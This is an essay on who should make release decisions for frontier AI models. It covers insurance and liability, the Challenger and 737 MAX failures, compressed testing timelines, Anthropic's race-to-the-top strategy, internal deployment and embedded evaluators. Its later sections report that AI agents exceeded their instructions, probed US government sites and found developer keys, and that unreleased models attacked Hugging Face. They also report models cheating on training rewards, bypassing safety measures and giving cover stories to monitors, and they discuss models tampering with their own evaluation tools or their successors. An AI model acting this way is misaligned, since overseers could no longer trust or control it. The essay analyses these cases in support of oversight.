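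Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that requiring liability insurance tends to improve incentives to take care when insurers can observe how careful the insured party is, and to weaken them when insurers cannot. To judge how careful a frontier developer is, an insurer would need to understand its tests and safeguards almost as well as an evaluator does.

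Insurers currently cover very little of the catastrophic risk from AI. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, according to Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Specialist AI liability policies pay out at most $50 million, a twentieth of the property damage that counts as a catastrophe in California (PYMNTS, *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*). Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not thousands of claims caused by the same error (reported by The Decoder). OpenAI and Anthropic have considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits they cannot fully insure against (Semafor, *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims*, 2025).

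Trout, who works for an AI insurer, proposes requiring the main developers to insure against catastrophic risks through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. American car insurers already improve safety together by funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Developers in a mutual would also have a financial reason to watch one another.

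Trout estimates that even the largest commercial insurance programmes cover no more than about $20 billion. In mid-2025, Trout thought that a sudden liability of that size would probably bankrupt most AI startups, with Anthropic a possible exception. Anthropic has since raised about $81 billion in its listing, so it now has more to lose and more reason to be careful. Its assets would still cover only a small fraction of $100 trillion in damage.

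### Reputation, customers and personal danger

A company also wants to keep its customers, who want models that do what they are told. Deleting files against instructions is an early sign of a control problem, but it also makes a model a poor product, so the market rewards a developer for fixing it. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that careful safety documentation serves commercial interests too. Roberto Tallarita thinks the best hope for private governance of AI safety is "to strike an alliance with the profit motive", according to Board Agenda.

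This alliance is stronger for some dangers than for others. Trout finds that markets deal better with accidents that hurt a company's customers than with accidents that hurt third parties. Customers can pay less for a dangerous product or stop using it, though they do this less effectively when they cannot judge its safety. The victims of a pathogen made with an AI model's help may never have bought anything from its developer. Filters on biological questions protect those people but also annoy customers who have legitimate questions, so a developer can lose business by using them.

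Reputation has a similar limit because developers partly share it. Trout compares a possible AI disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged the reputation of the whole nuclear industry. If an AI disaster did the same, the careless developer responsible would bear only part of the damage, and careful developers would bear the rest.

The financial model leaves out executives' interest in their own survival, which should make them more careful. A disaster that killed everyone would kill them too, whatever their company's legal liability, and no sensible person would risk that for slightly higher quarterly profits. But each executive faces roughly the same personal danger as everyone else and stands to gain far more, including a fortune and perhaps a place in history. Executives may also believe that a rival would create the same danger anyway. The chief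 executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 warning about extinction and went on building AI, so executives can evidently fear for their own lives and still go ahead.

### The value of knowing more

The developer's best claim to the decision is that it knows *p* better than anyone else. Suppose the developer knows *p* exactly, while an outside body applies society's limit of 0.05% but may estimate *p* as up to ten times too high or too low. When *p* is between 0.005% and 0.05%, the developer correctly goes ahead, and the outside body sometimes wrongly refuses. When *p* is between 0.05% and 1%, the developer always goes ahead when it should not, and the outside body often, or always, stops it. Below 0.005% or above 1%, both decide correctly.

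Wrongly refusing a model costs society at most $50 billion, whereas wrongly releasing one with a chance of disaster just under 1% costs about $950 billion on average. So the less informed body would do better here unless most models fell into the lower range. In the second case, the same error would matter much less than the company's excessive caution. Whether knowledge or incentives matter more therefore depends on how dangerous models are and how wrong outsiders would be.

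How often outsiders err depends partly on what the developer lets them learn. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show that OpenAI removed anything, and OpenAI had given METR valuable access, including to the model's raw reasoning. But Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that testers depend on access developers give voluntarily and so "have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

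The example also assumes that the company judges *p* without bias. Commercial pressure can distort that judgement, and two disasters in aerospace show how.

### Challenger and the 737 MAX

NASA, a public agency, had the authority to launch the space shuttle Challenger, but it relied on Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, to confirm that they were ready. On the evening before the launch in January 1986, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold weather could stop the rubber O-rings in the boosters from sealing properly. The company recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which its boosters had flown, and the forecast was far colder.

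NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company reversed its advice. The engineer Roger Boisjoly still objected, and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

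The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "in order to accommodate a major customer" and that NASA's most senior launch officials had not heard about the engineers' objections. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally someone would have had to prove it safe.

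In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the idea that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives. She argued that earlier shuttles had returned safely with damaged O-rings so often that engineers and managers had come to accept the damage, a process she called the normalization of deviance. If she is right, a company can gradually come to accept dangerous risks without anyone deciding that money matters more than safety.

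The Federal Aviation Administration had the authority to certify Boeing's 737 MAX, but it let Boeing employees do much of the checking. Boeing was trying to catch up with a competing Airbus model and wanted pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the airline's pilots needed that training.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. During development, a Boeing engineer asked whether the plane would be vulnerable if that sensor failed. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and found the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. The FAA certified the plane in 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first, FAA staff estimated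 that the fleet could suffer 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, yet the agency let it keep flying.

In its final report in 2020, a US House of Representatives committee blamed the 737 MAX crashes on production pressure, mistaken assumptions about pilots, concealment by Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA. It also criticised the conflict of interest facing Boeing employees who checked the company's work for the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure.

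The MAX cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, and the company would have made far more money by fixing the software first, so limited liability is a poor explanation for its decisions. The better explanation is that pressure to deliver made people underestimate the danger or keep quiet about it. If so, even a company that had to pay for all the harm could take too much risk. Neither case is a simple argument for public control, because NASA created much of the pressure on Thiokol, and the FAA had the power to refuse certification and didn't use it.

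The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The inquiries studied decisions that ended in disaster, and many launches that went ahead over objections surely ended well. Thiokol's engineers could also point to a specific part and temperature, whereas a worried AI researcher may have only an ambiguous test result. An objection based on such a result is easier to dismiss, but also more likely to be mistaken.

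AI developers can recover from some mistakes more easily than NASA could after launching Challenger. They can release a model to a few partners first, watch what happens and change the safeguards within hours. However, airlines could punish Boeing by buying from Airbus, and the FAA eventually grounded the 737 MAX. Many of the people an AI model might harm are not customers, and a model cannot be recalled once its weights are public.

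### Release dates and AI testing

AI developers seem to have shortened safety testing. In 2025, eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside described getting "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months (TechBriefly, 2025, relaying a Financial Times report). OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, and testers found some concerning capabilities only after two months. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are" (TechBriefly, 2025).

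Published testing times vary a good deal. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen compiled the figures below with AI and spot-checked the results.

| Model | Released | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruitment of testers began about seven months earlier |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR had an earlier version for 7 days |
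| o3 | April 2025 | METR worked for about three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR got access four weeks before release and worked for three |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested for 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Of the recent models covered here, only GPT-5 was available to an outside tester for that long. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

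Haste also affected the developer's own tests. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug the tools for evaluating it and to fix problems "under time pressure". A misaligned model could use such work to influence its own results, and Anthropic warned that hurried teams might accept code they did not fully understand. The company judged the risk from this model not significant. The disclosure is good evidence of time pressure because Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent it.

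By July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks for testing. They often had to share a single connection with other testers, so they quickly reached its usage limits and could not run large tests in the time they had.

Some short tests may have had causes other than commercial deadlines. Developers release smaller updates more often than they did in 2023, and a small update may need less testing. They also test during training, as Anthropic did with several versions of Opus 4.6, and automated tools save time. Developers sometimes put safety ahead of a launch date, too. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026)).

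Still, a company in the first case would have a clear financial reason to test too little. Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance of disaster from 0.12% to 0.02%. The month would cost the company $2 billion, mostly in business lost to rivals, and its customers $3 billion in delayed benefits. The company's expected loss from a disaster would fall by only $1 billion, so it would launch now. But society's expected loss would fall by $100 billion, at a cost of no more than $5 billion. If every developer had to wait the same month, rivals could not take that business, and most of the company's reason to hurry would disappear.

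## The case for leaving the decision to safety-focused developers

No rule makes all developers pause together, so a careful company has to decide what to do while its rivals keep going. Anthropic has chosen to stay at the frontier, arguing that a careful developer there leads rivals to adopt its safety practices. Dario Amodei calls this the "race to the top".

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes three ways a safety-focused developer could reduce risk across the industry. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, so other companies feel pressure to match them. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. Amodei says his aim is for the total risk from AI to be lower than if Anthropic did not exist, not to rush to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

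To support leaving release decisions to such a developer, the argument needs five premises:

1. Companies will build powerful AI even if any one of them stops.
2. A careful developer makes better release decisions than a careless one.
3. Only a developer at the frontier has the knowledge and influence to matter.
4. Its practices spread to rivals.
5. It stays careful when caution costs money.

### Someone else will build it

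Rivals would almost certainly keep developing AI if Anthropic stopped. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One company's exit would therefore probably delay the most powerful systems by months at most. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits.

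RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, put rough numbers on the argument. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if the careful company builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Having the careful company stop while others continue is then a bad choice, even to someone who finds a 20% chance of disaster appalling.

People have kept acting on this kind of reasoning after it stopped being true. Vendrov (2026), a former Anthropic employee, writes in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* that nobody can understand the company without imagining the physicists at Los Alamos after the first nuclear test. Many of those physicists had joined the project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. The comparison suggests that somebody outside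 Anthropic should keep checking how close its rivals are, though it doesn't refute Amodei, since those rivals are plainly real.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he has no confident answer about whether people may build such a dangerous technology because they expect to do it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". On this view, a developer can't treat the race as beyond its control while its own work speeds the race up.

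The premise is also a stronger argument for building a model than for releasing it. If a rival will have a similar model in six months, the company can still withhold its model and spend those six months helping people prepare.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, which it reported could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, no regulator could have demanded these steps, and no government could have stopped a wide release.

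Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to general customers on June 9. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the older Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5, answers requests on certain dangerous topics. Anthropic set these safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, but on average they affect fewer than 5% of sessions.

This episode is the best evidence for the argument. A careless developer could have sold the model in April. It also supports the premise about being at the frontier, because only the first company with such a model can give defenders a head start. Anthropic could have offered much less help if a less careful rival had built one first.

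But Just Security notes that within weeks, reports emerged of unauthorised users gaining access to Mythos, despite the restriction, and to other Anthropic models. The head start also addressed a danger that Anthropic itself had brought forward by building the model when it did.

A careful developer can also be wrong about which models are dangerous. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile from The Information, reports that before GPT-3's training began, Amodei's safety team at OpenAI worried that the model might reach human-level general intelligence. The concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months. GPT-3 fell far short of that level. Still, when a mistake could kill millions of people, it is better to overestimate the danger than to underestimate it.

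### Leading the race or following it

Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

That concession matters to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, because if a developer can race to the top from second place, it can have some of the good influence without setting the pace. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's "top" badly inadequate. If so, a company that leads in both capability and safety encourages its rivals to go faster in return for safeguards that wouldn't be enough.

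Anthropic has sometimes taken a stronger position than the one in the footnote. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place" in a list of criticisms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei agreed the company could have handled this comment and two other items on the list better. But he also replied that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier.

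RogerDearnaley's numbers can be extended to show what the disagreement is about. Let *q* be the chance that the careful company builds the decisive system, *r* the chance that things go well if a rival does, and *d* the loss from a faster race. The overall chance of a good outcome is

*q* × 80% + (1 − *q*) × *r* − *d*

The values of *q*, *r* and *d* below are invented.

| | Careful company stays out | Leads | Comes second |
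|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it builds the decisive system (*q*) | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of a good outcome if a rival builds it (*r*) | 60% | 65% | 64% |
| Loss from a faster race (*d*) | 0 points | 6 points | 2 points |
| Overall chance of a good outcome | 60% | 65% | 65.2% |

With these numbers, taking part is better than staying out, but leading is no better than coming second. This result is sensitive to the inputs. If leading subtracted 12 points instead of 6, the overall chance of success would be 59%, and the company would do better to stay out. Staying out would also be better if Mowshowitz is right that the "top" is inadequate and the careful company's own chance of success is 65% instead of 80%.

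Nobody has measured these quantities. Amodei's evidence that Anthropic should lead comes mostly from his experience of running it. He knows better than most people how rivals react, but he also has the most to gain from believing that his company should lead.

### How practices spread

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of one of its responsible practices. When such candidates accept an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can sometimes put similar pressure on them.

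This mechanism is plausible because good researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. Mowshowitz likes it but suspects that it produces some false signals. Candidates who want to look like a good cultural fit may cite a practice because Anthropic cares about it, and the companies they reject may then overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

Embedded evaluators are a quicker example. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that after Amodei committed Anthropic to them on September 12, Sam Altman promised within hours that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". Later that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, recommended similar steps for the industry. At least 11 companies had already followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework.

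The support had limits. Two days after the essay appeared, President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy". On September 17, Grech complained that neither Altman nor Musk had defended it since.

The mechanism should also work better for practices that sacrifice little revenue and are easy for job candidates to see, such as publishing a framework or admitting evaluators. A long delay costs far more, and a rival can gain from not copying it. A developer can also lead others to weaken their safety practices, as Williams and Freund feared would happen after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

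### Caution that costs money

In 2026 developers held back several times at some cost to themselves.

| Date | Decision | Who decided | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Anthropic | $100 million in help for defenders, plus lost sales |
| July | Pause training after the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | No public figure |
| September | Pause training of the latest models | OpenAI | "A real competitive cost", in the company's words |
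| By November 30 | Pause general releases of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | Anthropic | Some launches slipped |
| November | Delay pretraining of the next models | Anthropic | At least six weeks |

OpenAI paused training in September, hours after disclosing a review of incidents from the summer in which its agents had searched US government websites and gone beyond their instructions. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, and in another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also expected to pause again as AI developed. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down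 Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI moved resources towards safety after the earlier pause.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, mainly to improve the alignment of its next models and the security of their weights. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving later models.

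Six weeks is a real sacrifice if Amodei is right about the gaps between companies, because a developer with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it. But outsiders can't easily tell how much work has stopped. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for later stages of training. Jacob Young answered that an insider would probably expose a false claim made so publicly.

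Comparing the two companies complicates the argument. OpenAI, which relies much less on a reputation for caution, stopped training twice before Anthropic delayed it at all. This may be because OpenAI had more to fix, since its agents had already caused trouble, while Anthropic acted in advance. Even so, a developer without Anthropic's history or outlook can stop when the danger becomes embarrassing enough.

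Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 on November 9, two months after calling for a slowdown. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), compared with $10 for Fable 5 in June. A better and cheaper product puts pressure on competitors to respond. The release broke no commitment, because Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down and had not promised to do so alone, but it made the call less persuasive.

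Calvin's list contains larger examples, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slowdown. He offered his own list of Anthropic's sacrifices, which included backing California's SB 53 when that was politically risky, applying strict biological filters, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were large sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice. Together, the two lists show that Anthropic gives up revenue for safety fairly often while continuing to expand.

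### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that the company uses its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

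The Center for AI Safety, which also published the 2023 statement on extinction, organised it. The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and Soares. Oliver Hart, one of the two economists behind the idea of amoral drift, signed too. By November 24 it had more than 1,000 signatures, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

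Two of the signers, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, give their reasons in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Tegmark calls Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies on self-improvement, because it publicly warns of extinction while telling prospective investors that this work gives it a competitive advantage. The institute also cites the dropped pause commitment and Anthropic's lobbying, saying the company would not back an earlier California safety bill until legislators removed key provisions.

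Amodei disputes the charge of self-serving lobbying, saying that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Both accounts could be true, because they concern different bills.

The charge of hypocrisy is weaker if the danger depends on how carefully people build AI, as Amodei thinks. Aguirre wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improvement immediately and push for a law that makes competitors stop too. Amodei has asked for a law to limit the speed of self-improvement, but he won't stop first.

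The number and fame of the signers are weaker evidence than they look, because the signers disagree about what should happen. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside the founder of PauseAI, which wants development to halt. The two can't agree on whether Anthropic is moving too fast, but both object to one company gaining power through its reputation for safety.

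The test in the statement also differs from the one in Amodei's race-to-the-top argument. His argument depends on Anthropic being better than the likely alternatives, but according to the statement, Anthropic is not safe. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still fall short of what the situation requires. Someone who agrees could want Anthropic to stay in business and still object to its making release decisions alone.

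### A developer that trusts itself too much

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This objection applies even if the developer isn't greedy, and most strongly if it is completely sincere.

Suppose a developer puts the chance of disaster at 20% if a rival wins the race and 5% if the developer wins. It would then think racing was justified even if that added 10 percentage points of risk, since the total of 15% is still below 20%. But if the developer has overrated its own care, and the risk if it wins is really 15% before counting the risk added by racing, then racing to win raises the total from 20% to 25%. Almost any gain in computing power, money or political influence can look like a safety measure to a developer that reasons this way.

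Fines and lost contracts may not correct a safety-focused developer's mistaken deployment decision. They can change the mind of a company that wants profit, but a company that believes it is preventing extinction may accept the losses and carry on.

There is some weak evidence of this attitude at Anthropic. The profile that Z Finance translated quotes an investor who thought Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. Other investors complained that he ignored experienced people in the technology industry, even on serious threats to the company. These investors wanted more conventional management, and a safety-focused chief executive should sometimes refuse their advice. The distrust between rivals is more telling, because it makes them poor judges of which of them should win. According to the profile, Amodei has long feared that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling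 the most powerful AI. The heads of Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and the software company Palantir have criticised Amodei directly or indirectly, partly for having too much power himself.

In Anthropic's defence, a company seeking unchecked power would be unlikely to give outside evaluators employee-like access or ask Congress to regulate it. Amodei also told Calvin that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society". These are good signs, but evaluators can see a decision without being able to stop it, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has only indirect power over most launches. Amodei writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would settle this, and he names no one outside the company who would judge it.

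### Being at the frontier and having the last word

Much of the argument, where it succeeds, shows that a careful developer should exist and stay near the frontier, which is different from showing that it should have the final say over releases. If Anthropic had needed someone else's approval to launch Fable 5 in June, it could still have built Mythos, discovered its hacking abilities, warned defenders and designed the safeguards. It could also have told job candidates about its practices and published its research.

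The premises also compare a careful developer only with a careless one. Even if Anthropic makes better decisions than a reckless rival, it does not follow that it makes better decisions than a public body or an independent panel with access to Anthropic's evidence.

Another problem with leaving the decision to careful developers is that no one certifies which developers are careful enough. Each company currently decides for its own models, so the arrangement that lets Anthropic hold back Mythos also lets the next developer sell something similar on the first day. Just Security calls Anthropic's choices reasonable but warns that the next company's might not be, and that relief "is not the same as security". Careless rivals are a good reason for Anthropic to stay in the race, but they are just as good a reason not to give every developer the final say.

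Defenders can reply that an outside authority might be less careful than the developer. Anthropic's clash with the US defense department in 2026 shows that officials do not always want more restrictions. A government with sole authority could insist on a release that the developer thought unsafe.

This reply supports a right to refuse deployment, which a developer could keep without having the sole right to approve it. Suppose a developer wrongly approves 10% of dangerous models and an outside body wrongly approves 20%. If both must approve a model and their errors are independent, only 2% of dangerous models are approved. Requiring both approvals also increases mistaken refusals. If each wrongly refuses 10% of safe models, together they block 19%. The errors won't be fully independent if the outside body relies on the developer's own tests, so a second approval is most useful when the reviewers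 can gather some of the evidence themselves.

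## Use inside the company and outside evaluators

A second approval required before every public release would come too late to prevent harm while a developer's own staff were using the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks of losing control arise in this period. A misaligned model might run itself somewhere in the company without permission or tamper with its successor's training. Tests of the finished model also reveal little about the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model.

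A model used inside the company can pass a hidden flaw to its successor. Suppose model A has such a flaw, and the company uses A to select training data for model B. Even if the company decides not to release A, the flaw could reach the public through B. Some proposals therefore call for a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one.

The clearest case of harm before release is the attack on Hugging Face by unreleased OpenAI models in the summer of 2026. Apollo Research points out that the problem arose so early in development that testing the final version could not have caught it. Amodei thinks every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

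Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. But internal deployment rarely has a launch date at which to apply them. A company might let ten researchers try a model, open it to all its engineers, connect it to the systems that run experiments, and eventually leave it working overnight unmonitored. Each step is a deployment decision, and a fairly junior manager might make it. A rule that required approval only for the start of internal use would cover only the least risky step.

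One solution is to assess the company instead of the model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and explained how they used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models are released. However, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

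### Models that employees doubt they can release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reports that many employees at both companies no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models far more powerful than anything the companies had released, and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician had used one unreleased model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

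These people blamed two developments. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. More capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by bypassing safety measures. They also show less of their reasoning, and some of the most advanced have given cover stories to the people monitoring them. One researcher said that if models became smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

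Some of the people Mills interviewed thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Intermediate proposals would reserve future frontier models for internal use, perhaps while the companies sold narrower products for business, science and mathematics. Under every proposal except an end to training, the companies would still have stronger models and would have to control them.

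OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson pointed to the company's recent delay in pretraining. Neither company disputed in its reply that the debate is happening. Researchers and other employees told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

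The article is good evidence of a serious disagreement, but weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are. It names none of its sources, some of whom work outside OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives no test results that an outsider could check. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the thousands the two companies employ, so "many employees" could mean a majority of safety researchers or a worried minority. The article also doesn't describe a case in which executives released a model over their staff's objections. Its headline calls the models "too powerful to ever release", but some of its sources think the problem can be fixed.

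### Keeping the strongest models inside

If companies keep their strongest models for internal use, a few executives alone decide what the world's most capable AI systems work on. The executives could use these systems to build better models, enter new industries or look for weaknesses in other people's computers. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* warned in 2025 that a company could accumulate a great deal of power this way before outsiders noticed.

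The public would also lose its chance to examine the models. Users and independent researchers find faults that developers miss, but they can study only the models they can use. Legislators would judge AI by products much weaker than the models companies use internally. A law that restricted only public releases could make this worse, because a company could comply and still profit from using its models internally.

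The counterargument is that release spreads the danger. Criminals as well as researchers can use a model on general sale, and rivals can train their own models on its answers. Use by a thousand employees is much easier to monitor than use by a hundred million customers, but this helps only if someone does the monitoring.

Keeping a model inside the company protects against some dangers better than others. It works well against outsiders who want help with a weapon, as long as nobody steals the model. It helps much less when the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, because the developer may already have given it access to the company's most sensitive systems. If the danger is that the company will abuse its own power, secrecy makes that danger worse.

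Selling narrow products made with the strongest models would spread some of the benefits but restore little scrutiny. A chemist could buy a useful list of molecules without learning whether the model that produced it cheats on its safety tests. If customers cannot examine the strongest models, someone else outside the company has to examine them.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators verify whether a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company wants evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it does and to share their conclusions with the public.

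Six people from METR began this work at Anthropic in October. Their access to internal tools and systems is almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

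METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much redaction can matter. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is reasonable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could intensify the race between developers. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement on the points they would most have wanted to check. METR did list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

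Brinsa's account in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) shows how METR's access helped the public, though Brinsa complains that the public got "the verdict without the evidence". Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Without an outside reader of both versions, the public would probably not have known that the company was less sure than its public report suggested.

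Deep access also creates a security risk, because every outside group that holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two near misses. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it has since spent more on security.

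### OpenAI's four assessors

The programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on November 16, is narrower than the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised in September. Each of its four assessors has a particular task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
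- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating during a six-week pilot.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements.

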